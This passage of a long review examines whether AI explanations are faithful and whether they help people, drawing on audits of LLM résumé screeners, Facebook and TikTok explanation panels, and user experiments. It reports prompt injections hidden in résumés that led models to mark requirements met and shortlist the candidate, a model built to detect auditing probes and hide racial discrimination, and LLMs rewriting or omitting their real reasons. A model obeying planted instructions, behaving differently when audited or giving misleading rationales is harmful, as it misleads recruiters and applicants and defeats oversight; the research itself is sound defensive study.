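The scores also depend on how far the researchers move a value. In one check on two of the models, changing the first-named field to its opposite extreme gave an average necessity score of 0.573 for advisors, while changing it to the nearest alternative gave 0.412. Neither score is the field's "true" influence, because the large change tests what would happen to a very different client and the small one tests how easily this client's match could shift.

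Invented profiles, like some SHAP baselines, can combine values that rarely occur together, and a model may respond to them differently than to real profiles. The researchers checked 30 samples from the two tasks for realistic combinations before the main test, but changing one field to its opposite extreme can still produce an odd client, such as a retired 25-year-old. BNY could not release the records because they reflect its own evaluation formats, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same data.

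The models also had to choose their reasons from a fixed list of field names. When the researchers let a model use its own words and asked the same question again, the wording changed in 93 per cent of the three positions, compared with 24 per cent when the names were fixed. Many of those changes were probably paraphrases, but a live panel that writes freely would be harder to test. The task was to choose one advisor, so the results don't show whether a model can explain why it would place one advisor fourth and another fifth.

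These limitations don't make the result easy to dismiss. The necessity and sufficiency tests have different weaknesses, yet the share of answers that left out a stronger field was almost the same in both.

### Résumé screeners that don't mention race or gender

In hiring, the omitted factor may be one that an employer must not use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts warned against bias. In a simple version of the task, the models treated the two candidates in each pair almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by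 up to 12 per cent between groups. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The models' written reasons gave no sign of this. They justified the decisions in neutral terms, so a recruiter reading them would have found nothing to object to. Removing names might not solve the problem. In another test, the résumés were anonymous but listed membership of a university's alumni network, and the models' decisions still differed between historically Black universities and mainly white ones.

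A university can suggest prestige or region as well as race, so that test alone can't identify the cause. Karvonen and Marks therefore looked inside the models they could modify. They found the patterns of internal activity that differed between Black and white candidates, or between men and women, and set them to a neutral midpoint. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 per cent, and typically below 1 per cent. They had found these patterns with a separate set of invented examples, which makes it more likely that the patterns represented race and gender rather than a quirk of the résumés. This is stronger evidence than changing an input can provide, because it links the decision to something the model computed that was missing from its stated reasons.

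Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which factors to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. A language model reads a small sample of résumés and suggests factors that might matter. The software then writes two versions of each résumé, one with more of the factor and one with less, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. A factor counts as hidden if significantly more decisions flip one way than the other and the model being tested cites the factor in at most 30 per cent of the flipped decisions. Even saying that a factor played no part counts as citing it, which makes the test lenient.

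The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. Every model had at least one hidden race or gender effect, usually of 3 to 5 percentage points, and all of these effects favoured Black candidates or women. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, a factor nobody had suggested in advance. When the researchers applied the method to loan applications, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, though it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the flipped decisions. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

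Two details qualify these findings. Of the combinations of model and factor that did not count as hidden, 83 per cent were ruled out because the model had cited the factor, so models quite often do mention the factors that affect their output. Across all the tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero for about a third of the hidden effects, so some of those effects may not be real.

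The direction of bias can also change within a few years. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen models, each tested on over 24,000 pairs of applications. It reports that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports an advantage for women and Black candidates across 29 models, and a penalty for disabled candidates. Both papers examine decisions rather than stated reasons, but their results mean that an audit of an older model is a poor guide to which factor a current panel might be hiding.

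### Reasons that change with the decision

A screening panel that shows a checklist of qualifications is easier to audit than one that lists influences, because the auditor can compare each entry with the résumé. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and varied which qualifications each one contained. Four models marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. They reliably detected added qualifications, but the detection rate for removed required qualifications ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A checklist from MiniMax-M3 would often credit a candidate with a qualification missing from the résumé.

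Some influences would never appear on such a checklist. When Roy and colleagues asked the models to choose the better of two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. The real reason one candidate ranked above another would sometimes be the order in which the software had loaded the files.

Roy and colleagues also tested what happens to the reasons when someone tries to change a decision. In some trials, a user without the authority to do so told the model to shortlist a candidate who lacked a required qualification. In others, the résumé itself contained instructions to the model. In 2,191 comparisons, the model's original decision was the opposite of what the intruder wanted. The justification had a new problem in all 93 cases where the decision reversed, but in only 8 of the 2,098 where it held.

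The figure of 93 out of 93 is less surprising than it looks, because the résumé and the hiring rules had not changed. A model that reversed its decision therefore had to misread the evidence, contradict itself or accept an exception that nobody had authorised. It matters to a recruiter which of these happened. The error is obvious if a shortlisted candidate's checklist has an entry marked "not met". But in one of the researchers' examples, the model changed the entry from "not met" to "met" and rewrote the explanation to fit. The record was then consistent, so a recruiter could find the error only by comparing it with the résumé.

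### Why Facebook showed you this advertisement

Researchers who study a live platform usually can't see the model or edit its inputs, but they can control their own behaviour and compare it with the reasons the platform gives. Advertising is particularly well suited to these audits because auditors can place the ads themselves.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues used this approach to audit Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. Their browser extension collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 users. They then bought advertisements aimed at some of the same people, so they knew which attributes each advertisement targeted. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of the users.

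No explanation in the main dataset named more than one targeting attribute. To find out whether advertisers had chosen only one, the researchers ran 79 campaigns that required users to have two or three attributes. Facebook still showed only one. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook appeared to choose the one that the most users had. All 52 explanations they collected in this test followed that pattern. For example, when a campaign targeted people interested in both video games and photography, Facebook mentioned video games, which it listed as an interest of 915 million people, and left out photography, which it listed for 659 million.

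The common attribute usually explains less about why this person saw the advertisement and others didn't. The rule also makes it easy for advertisers to hide their targeting. An advertiser targeting a sensitive attribute can add a second attribute of the same type that nearly everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, and Facebook will probably show that one instead.

The explanations also suggested reasons that did not exist. After the main reason, Facebook usually added that there may be others, including that the advertiser wanted to reach people in a certain place. In 65 campaigns, the researchers selected no location, but every explanation still suggested one, which matched where the user was at the time. Andreou and colleagues classify these explanations as misleading but not strictly incorrect, because they use the word "may".

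The 35 users were colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so the sample can't establish how common each type of explanation was across Facebook, but a single counterexample is enough to show that the explanations were incomplete. Even a full list of attributes would have covered only the advertiser's part of the process, because Facebook also ran an auction to decide which eligible advertisements each person saw.

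Facebook's owner, Meta, has since introduced tools that find an audience without detailed instructions from the advertiser. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) examined 3,868 advertisements collected from 201 people in early 2024, after this change. Among those for local businesses and events, which make sense only in one area, 67 per cent had explanations containing only generic facts, such as the user's age, language and presence in the United States. The explanations for another 17 per cent cited an interest, and those for the remaining 16 per cent cited the user's activity.

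The generic explanations might accurately describe what the advertiser selected. If a local gym chose "adults in the United States" and Meta's software found the people nearby, the panel would correctly report the gym's choice but omit the software's, which mattered more. Castleman and Korolova think the new tools are a likely cause, but Meta does not disclose which advertisements use them. They also asked some participants to choose "See less" for parenting or weight control, and found no significant fall in advertisements on those topics compared with people who hadn't. Most explanations for the remaining advertisements on those topics were again generic and did not show users what else they could change.

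### "You commented on similar videos"

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) examined the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video, using automated accounts whose every action the researchers controlled. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation regardless of who was watching.

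An account's history is enough to prove the claim about comments false, without any knowledge of how TikTok ranks videos, because something the user never did can't have influenced the ranking. Social Media Today reported when the panel appeared that TikTok said the reasons "may include" those listed, but this cautious wording would be a weak defence.

Later research has mostly tested TikTok's recommendations and controls, not its explanations. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier audits of what personalises the feed for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They found that watching a video had the strongest effect, whereas one of the earlier studies had found that following an account did. They also found that using a different measure could reverse a finding on the same data. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t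 for You*, tested the "Not Interested" button. It was the most effective way to reject a topic, but for many accounts the topic took over the feed again once the button presses stopped.

The explanation panel that Mousavi and colleagues studied has also disappeared, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Checkbox*. The 34 per cent figure therefore describes an earlier version of TikTok, not the current app.

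Official audits might seem the natural way to keep such findings up to date. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. For recommender systems, they concentrated on the rules that let users change how a feed works or switch off profiling. The accounting firm EY, which audited the first three, used a different test for YouTube than for Meta's platforms:

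- **YouTube:** EY changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the settings had an effect. Its report did not say how large the effect was.
- **Facebook and Instagram:** EY checked that users could find and change the option. The two reports were nearly identical.
- **TikTok:** the auditor, KPMG, said it could not get enough evidence to determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period.

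These procedures test whether a control exists or has some effect, but none compares a stated reason with what an account actually did, so TikTok's false claim about comments could have passed unnoticed. Solarova and colleagues also observed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They recommend that official auditors adopt the researchers' method of running controlled accounts over weeks or months.

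### Explanations built to hide a factor

No one designed the omissions at BNY or in the résumé tests, but two papers from 2020 showed that a company could hide a factor on purpose.

LIME and SHAP send a model altered records, which often look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues built a model that could recognise these records. It discriminated by race when it scored real people, but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered record. LIME and SHAP reported harmless factors because the outputs they analysed came mostly from the harmless rule. An auditor who tests a system with obviously artificial profiles could be misled in the same way.

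Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how misleading explanations affect people's trust in a model. They took a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and produced explanations that closely reproduced its decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors. This is possible because other facts about a defendant can be correlated with race and gender, so closely matching a model's output doesn't guarantee that an explanation names the inputs the model used. People with relevant legal knowledge were much more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading ones that revealed its use of race and gender.

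Carmichael and Scheirer later proposed a way to detect models that behave differently on artificial records. Laberge and colleagues showed in 2023 that a company can make SHAP understate a sensitive factor without changing the model, by carefully selecting the people who serve as the baseline. Every designer has to choose a baseline, so this attack is hard to distinguish from an ordinary setting.

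When a language model screens résumés, applicants can also manipulate the explanation. Roy and colleagues hid instructions in résumés, including one to mark every required qualification as met and shortlist the candidate. Without protection, three of the four models frequently followed them. Warning the model that the résumé was not a source of instructions, and replacing the spaces in the résumé's text with a special character, made this much less frequent for two of the three, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the hidden instructions. A recruiter would see a recommendation and a full list of met requirements without knowing that the candidate had dictated both.

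### From a false reason to a misled reader

One clear case, such as the TikTok account with no comments, is enough to prove that a panel gives false reasons. Incompleteness is almost as easy to prove, but it isn't always a fault. A panel that shows three of eighteen factors is misleading when it presents those three as the most important and they aren't, or when the rule for choosing them favours the least informative, as Facebook's did.

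A clean result proves less than a failed one. If removing a listed factor lowers the score as predicted, the panel was correct about that factor on that CV. The score may still depend on something the auditor never thought to change, and the result may differ after the next update to the ranking system.

Comparing a panel with the model cannot establish that anyone was misled. The TikTok user who never comments can see at once that the reason is wrong. A recruiter may read a false reason, open the CV anyway and make the same choice she would have made without the panel. She may also read a true reason and give it far too much weight. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people their explanations but measured trust in a model, not the quality of decisions. Pawar and colleagues didn't test whether their models' explanations help people decide better, and Roy and colleagues say it is still unknown whether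 clearer records help reviewers catch mistakes. To find out whether panels mislead people or help them, researchers have to give people a panel and a decision to make, and include cases where the system is wrong.

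## Controlled experiments on showing contributing factors

Most experiments of this kind follow the same plan. People judge a series of cases whose answers the researchers already know, such as whether a review is positive. The researchers randomly assign each person to work alone, to see a model's answer to each case, or to see the answer with an explanation. They make sure that some of the model's answers are wrong. Then they count how often people are right, ideally with separate counts for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong.

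To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare people who see an explained answer with people who see the same answer unexplained. If the comparison is with people working alone, most of the gain may come from the answer itself. The recruiter will see a ranked list with or without panels, so the first comparison is the relevant one for her.

The model's accuracy matters too. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier studies in which people did better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. In all eight, the AI would have done better still without the people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the AI, which scored 87 per cent by itself. In such a task, anything that makes people defer more will raise their score, just as the recruiter's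 total rose when a panel made her follow every ranking more often.

Nearly all of these tasks involve single cases, usually with two possible answers. Some of what they measure should carry over to ranked lists, such as whether readers notice a flawed reason and how much effort they put into checking it. Other results may not, because anyone who spots a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question also knows the right one. A recruiter who doubts that the top two of five candidates are the best pair still has nine other pairs to choose from. Single-case tasks also can't show how readers divide their attention among five panels, or whether they read the later ones.

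### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's so that participants would not benefit from following it blindly. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law questions. For the reviews, people could earn an extra bonus only by scoring above 90 per cent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

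The comparison group saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, so the experiment tested what explanations added to these. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that LIME identified as having pushed the AI towards its answer. Some versions also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. For the law questions, the researchers shortened the arguments in a preparation book and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong options.

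On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence figure, and 88 per cent when the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer. On all three tasks, no explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence figure alone. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

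The book reviews were an exception, because people shown an explanation did about 5 per cent better than the comparison group even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided. People could also have learned to discount the AI, since they saw after every review whether they had been right.

The arguments shown with the law questions were rationalisations in the strict sense, because whoever wrote them knew nothing about how the AI had reached its answer and made a case for whichever option it might have chosen. LIME's highlights on the beer reviews did come from the model, but they had much the same effect as these arguments. When the researchers replaced the highlights with phrases chosen by a person, accuracy did not change significantly. In these tasks, whether an explanation came from the model seems to have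 made little difference to how well people judged.

### A formula and an overpriced flat

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people the model itself to test whether a completely faithful explanation would help them do better. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone who had a model saw the same facts about each flat and the same predicted price, but only some saw the formula. The simpler of two formulas used only two facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

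In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have helped, since the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula counts bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one, and seeing the model's formula made estimates worse.

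People missed the cause of the error even though it was on the screen in a simple sum. In the other two experiments, the formula did no harm when people had to estimate every price before they saw the model, and no significant harm when a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably took up people's attention, so they didn't notice how odd the flat was.

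A hiring panel could go wrong in the same way. A recruiter working through three accurate factors for Adams is thinking about the system's inputs, when the reason to doubt the ranking may be in Costa's cover letter. But reading a formula takes more attention than reading a short list of factors, and the participants were members of the public pricing flats for a small fixed fee. A professional might see at once that few people would want a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

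### Mazes and the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't save people any work. For example, reading an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people who want to avoid that effort will accept the AI's answer with or without an explanation. They expect people to check explanations more often, and accept fewer wrong answers, when checking is much easier than doing the task.

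To test this, the researchers used mazes because they could adjust the difficulty. Each maze had four exits, only one of which people could reach from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the named exit. The researchers had expected an improvement on medium mazes too, so the path apparently has to save a lot of effort to reduce over-reliance. In further studies, which brought the total to 731 people, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted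 path instead of a written list of turns, and it fell when correct answers earned more money.

These results show that people do not always accept an answer just because an AI explains it. But the explanations were unusually good, because a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Few ranking panels could meet either condition.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify that the AI's answer is correct. On this view, even a clear and accurate description of the AI's reasoning is not enough. Fok and Weld also argue that explanations in earlier studies rarely allowed such checks, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

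In the hiring example, the recruiter can compare "eight years in payroll" with the dates on Adams's CV and catch a counting error. But checking that one input doesn't verify that Adams belongs above Costa, which also depends on how much eight years should count and on facts the panel leaves out. A panel could therefore help her catch bad data but not a bad scoring rule. It may be fairer to read the argument this way than as showing that panels are useless, because bad data is common enough to matter.

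Fok and Weld also distinguish two standards for reliance. Following a wrong answer is a mistake if reliance is judged by the outcome, but it may have been a sensible strategy if the AI is usually better than the person and nothing in the case revealed the error. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of explaining each prediction afterwards. Such testing could show a company how far to trust its ranking system in general, but not whether a particular list is bad.

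### Sparrows, suspicious emails and used cars

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that come closer to meeting Fok and Weld's condition. They used a type of model that first predicts whether certain recognisable features are present, such as a striped chest in a photograph of a sparrow, and then calculates its answer from those features alone. The features are a faithful explanation by design, and anyone can check them against the picture.

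The researchers tested 705 people in four groups. The first group worked alone, the second saw the model's answer, the third saw the answer and six features, and the fourth could also correct the features and watch the answer change. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

| Version | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
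| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features people could correct | 83% | 83% |

In the first experiment, people decided whether emails were fraudulent. Overall, showing the features alongside the model's answer made no significant difference. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw the features were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. A useful panel should produce this pattern, but the result only just reached statistical significance and did not recur in the sparrow task.

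In the sparrow experiment, people did significantly better with the explained versions than working alone, while people given only the answer did not. But the explained versions were not significantly better than the answer by itself, which weakens the evidence for explanations. About a third of the people who could correct the features never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the answer alone. The people who used the controls may have been more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email experiment.

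*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that look more like an ordinary "Why this match?" panel. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw a few contributing factors computed with SHAP. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. Over the twelve cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made their judgements slightly less accurate overall.

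Matschak and colleagues report that people who saw the factors rated the AI as more transparent. In the statistical model, higher perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful changes of mind (a standardised effect of −0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes (+0.428 together). Overall, higher perceived transparency was associated with more harmful changes (+0.173).

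The experiment supports this account less firmly than it first appears to. It randomized who saw the factors, but not who found the AI transparent, competent or responsible. Participants rated the AI after the task, so someone who had followed it throughout might have called it competent to make sense of having done so. The correlation between seeing the factors and making harmful changes was 0.105, too small in a sample of 200 to distinguish from chance. Perceived transparency also had almost the same net association with helpful changes (+0.174) as with harmful ones. The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

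The kind of explanation may also matter. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan applications to approve or reject. Lists of contributing factors did not improve accuracy compared with other forms of AI support, but counterfactual explanations did. Counterfactual explanations also increased reliance on the AI when it was right. People found them harder to understand, so satisfaction surveys would probably have favoured a less effective design.

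### When the advice is right and the reason is wrong

In the maze experiments, right answers always came with sound explanations and wrong answers with flawed ones. The audits suggest that this pattern is less consistent in real panels. A language model at BNY could choose a suitable advisor and still list the wrong fields as the reasons. A careful reader who spotted the false reason might then reject good advice.

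Experimenters have paid much less attention to good advice with a false reason than to bad advice with a persuasive one. The models that Bogani and colleagues tested can produce such advice, since they can misread one feature of a sparrow and still name the right species. The researchers did not systematically vary how often this happened, but their exploratory analyses are consistent with people trusting the model less, and discounting its good answers, after seeing misread features. In an early trial by Bansal and colleagues, highlighted words that seemed unrelated to the AI's answer confused people. Neither finding shows how often false reasons lead people to reject good advice. If this happens often, an unfaithful panel can do harm even when the ranking beside it is correct.

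### What the pooled results compare

Meta-analyses have combined experiments like these, measuring differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27, including some of the same experiments. Both compared AI with explanations to no AI and to AI without explanations, and it is easy to quote the number for the wrong comparison.

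Two other analyses compare the performance of people working with AI to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers more than 100 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a successor to that analysis in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the estimate with little human involvement.

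| Comparison | Source | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | +0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained AI against no AI | Haag | +0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Schemmer and colleagues | +0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Haag | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
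| People with AI against the better of the two alone | *AutoAnalysis* | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Haag's meta-analysis found that explained AI had a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations over unexplained AI, based on 7,706 people. In Bansal's beer task, where the scores of people who saw the AI's answer and confidence figure had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, that would be less than half a point, or about one extra correct answer in 200. The meta-analysis also found a moderate benefit from explained AI compared with no AI, based on 4,589 people. A vendor could truthfully cite that result, but it mostly reflects the value of the AI's answers.

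Even this small benefit is uncertain. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, such as a poorly documented method of assigning people to groups. The benefit was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not significantly different from zero. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall benefit to 0.07, which was no longer significant. Lists of contributing factors had a small but significant benefit of 0.11, while counterfactuals had none, contrary to what Cau and Spano found with loans. However, the differences between types of explanation could easily have been due to chance.

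How each analysis defined an explanation also affects these figures. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure alone as an explanation, whereas Haag put some systems that showed one in the unexplained group. Both analyses measured accuracy over all cases, so a small positive result could come from persuasion alone. Neither included ranking tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and hurt when the AI was better. The negative numbers in the last two rows don't mean that AI makes people worse. They don't measure the effect of explanations either, but they set the standard a panel has to meet. If a ranking system is better than the recruiters who use it, they have to catch enough of its mistakes to make up for the good rankings they overturn.

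### Three explanations for the results

The simplest of several reasons researchers have proposed for the effects of explanations is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever reasons it gives, and so follow the system more often in every case. The results for beer reviews and law questions fit this account, as does the link between perceived competence and harmful changes of mind in the used-car experiment. The results for flats do not fit it well. In the first of those experiments, people who saw the simple formula had slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the output of the more complicated one, yet they followed it no more closely on ordinary flats. A placebo explanation would test the idea directly, but none of these experiments included one.

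The effort of checking is a better-supported explanation, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied it directly and over-reliance changed as they had predicted in most cases. It also explains why arguments about law questions didn't help people catch errors. But making checking easy isn't enough. Checking the simple price formula took seconds, and people still gave an absurd price too much weight. They may have had no reason to think that this flat needed checking, which would explain why a one-line warning worked so well. People need a reason to be suspicious before the effort required can predict whether they will check.

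Prior belief is a plausible explanation. Readers may accept a reason that agrees with what they already think and look harder at one that doesn't. People who had priced the flats before seeing the model could compare it with their own opinion, and the formula did not mislead them. On the book reviews, where most people could see for themselves that the AI was wrong, a persuasive explanation did no damage. This would be worrying for hiring. The recruiter has no reason to object to a rationalisation such as Brandt's certificate and team leadership, but she might have questioned the ranking if the panel had said "works for an employer whose profiles recruiters often open".

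The evidence for this account is indirect, since none of these researchers deliberately varied whether an explanation agreed with people's beliefs. Explanations can also change the beliefs people use to judge them. Haag cites a 2023 experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information when investing, sometimes to their detriment. A recruiter who has read several hundred panels that list years of experience as a strength may start to look for it herself, and would then be less likely to notice when the system gives it too much weight.

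## Experiments on match scores and confidence figures

The recruiter sees the 92 beside Adams's name before she reads any of the reasons. The number is easy to read and seems to show how far she should trust the ranking. Its usefulness as a guide depends on what it measures and on whether she has better information to rely on when it is low.

### What "92% match" can mean

At least four different calculations could put "92% match" beside Adams:

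- A rescaled score. The software converts its raw scores so that the best possible application gets 100, and Adams has 92 per cent of the available points.
- A percentile. Adams scored higher than 92 per cent of the applicants. The figure would rise if fifty weak candidates applied tomorrow, though nothing about Adams had changed.
- A similarity. The software measures how closely the CV resembles the advertisement, so a candidate who copied the advertisement could beat Adams.
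- A probability. Adams has a 92 per cent chance of some specified result, such as passing the interview.

Only a probability can be checked for calibration, because only a probability predicts how often something will happen.

Ranking models seldom produce scores that can be read as confidence figures. *MLPlatt* (2026) explains that the usual training methods are unaffected by changes to the scores that preserve their order, so a score has meaning only relative to others in the same list. A score of 92 for a payroll job and a score of 92 for a warehouse job need not indicate equally good candidates. The paper's method converts such scores into probabilities that a user will click, without changing the order. A recruiter could mistake an accurate 92 per cent chance of a click for a 92 per cent chance of a good hire.

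### Good order, bad percentages

A figure is calibrated if events given a probability of *p* happen in a share *p* of cases:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the figure on the screen, and $Y$ is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the figure is the chance of passing an interview, and the company interviews 100 candidates to check it.

| Figure shown | Candidates | Passed | Share who passed | Gap |
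|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 35 points |
| 85% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 55 points |
| 75% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 65 points |

Researchers often summarise the gaps as the expected calibration error, which weights each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

$N$ is the total number of candidates, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence figure in that group and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share who passed. The error here is 0.2 × 35 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.5 × 65 = 56 percentage points, which is very large.

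The order is quite good, however. A randomly chosen candidate who passed has a higher figure than a randomly chosen candidate who failed about 75 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Changing the three figures to 60, 30 and 10 per cent would make them perfectly calibrated without changing the order. Conversely, a system that gave all 100 candidates a figure of 26 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, since 26 of them passed, but it couldn't rank anyone.

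A company that checks only the order will therefore miss inaccurate match percentages. The standard measures of ranking quality depend only on the order, and *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) found that almost no earlier research on ranking had examined calibration.

Even with a calibrated figure for each candidate, a recruiter may not know whether Adams and Brandt are the right two. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration separately for a whole order, for the order of some of the items (such as Adams above Costa) and for the top few places. They prove that calibration for whole orders guarantees the other two kinds, but that neither of those guarantees the other. So a system could give accurate odds for every pair of candidates and still be overconfident about the shortlist. They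 also tested popular models that predict orderings and found that many were poorly calibrated.

### Guessing incomes with a confidence figure

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a confidence figure that they had found to be well calibrated. They asked 72 people recruited online to judge whether individuals in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave eight facts, such as age and occupation, and showed how many in ten people with each characteristic earned more than that amount. After 20 practice profiles, each person judged 40 more. They answered first, then saw information from an AI, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

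Some people saw a confidence figure, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", and others didn't. The researchers also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before deciding to accept it, and whether the AI had the marital status of the individual being judged. That made eight versions with nine people in each. They chose profiles evenly across confidence levels from 50 to 100 per cent, so the AI got more hard cases than usual and was right 75 per cent of the time. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time.

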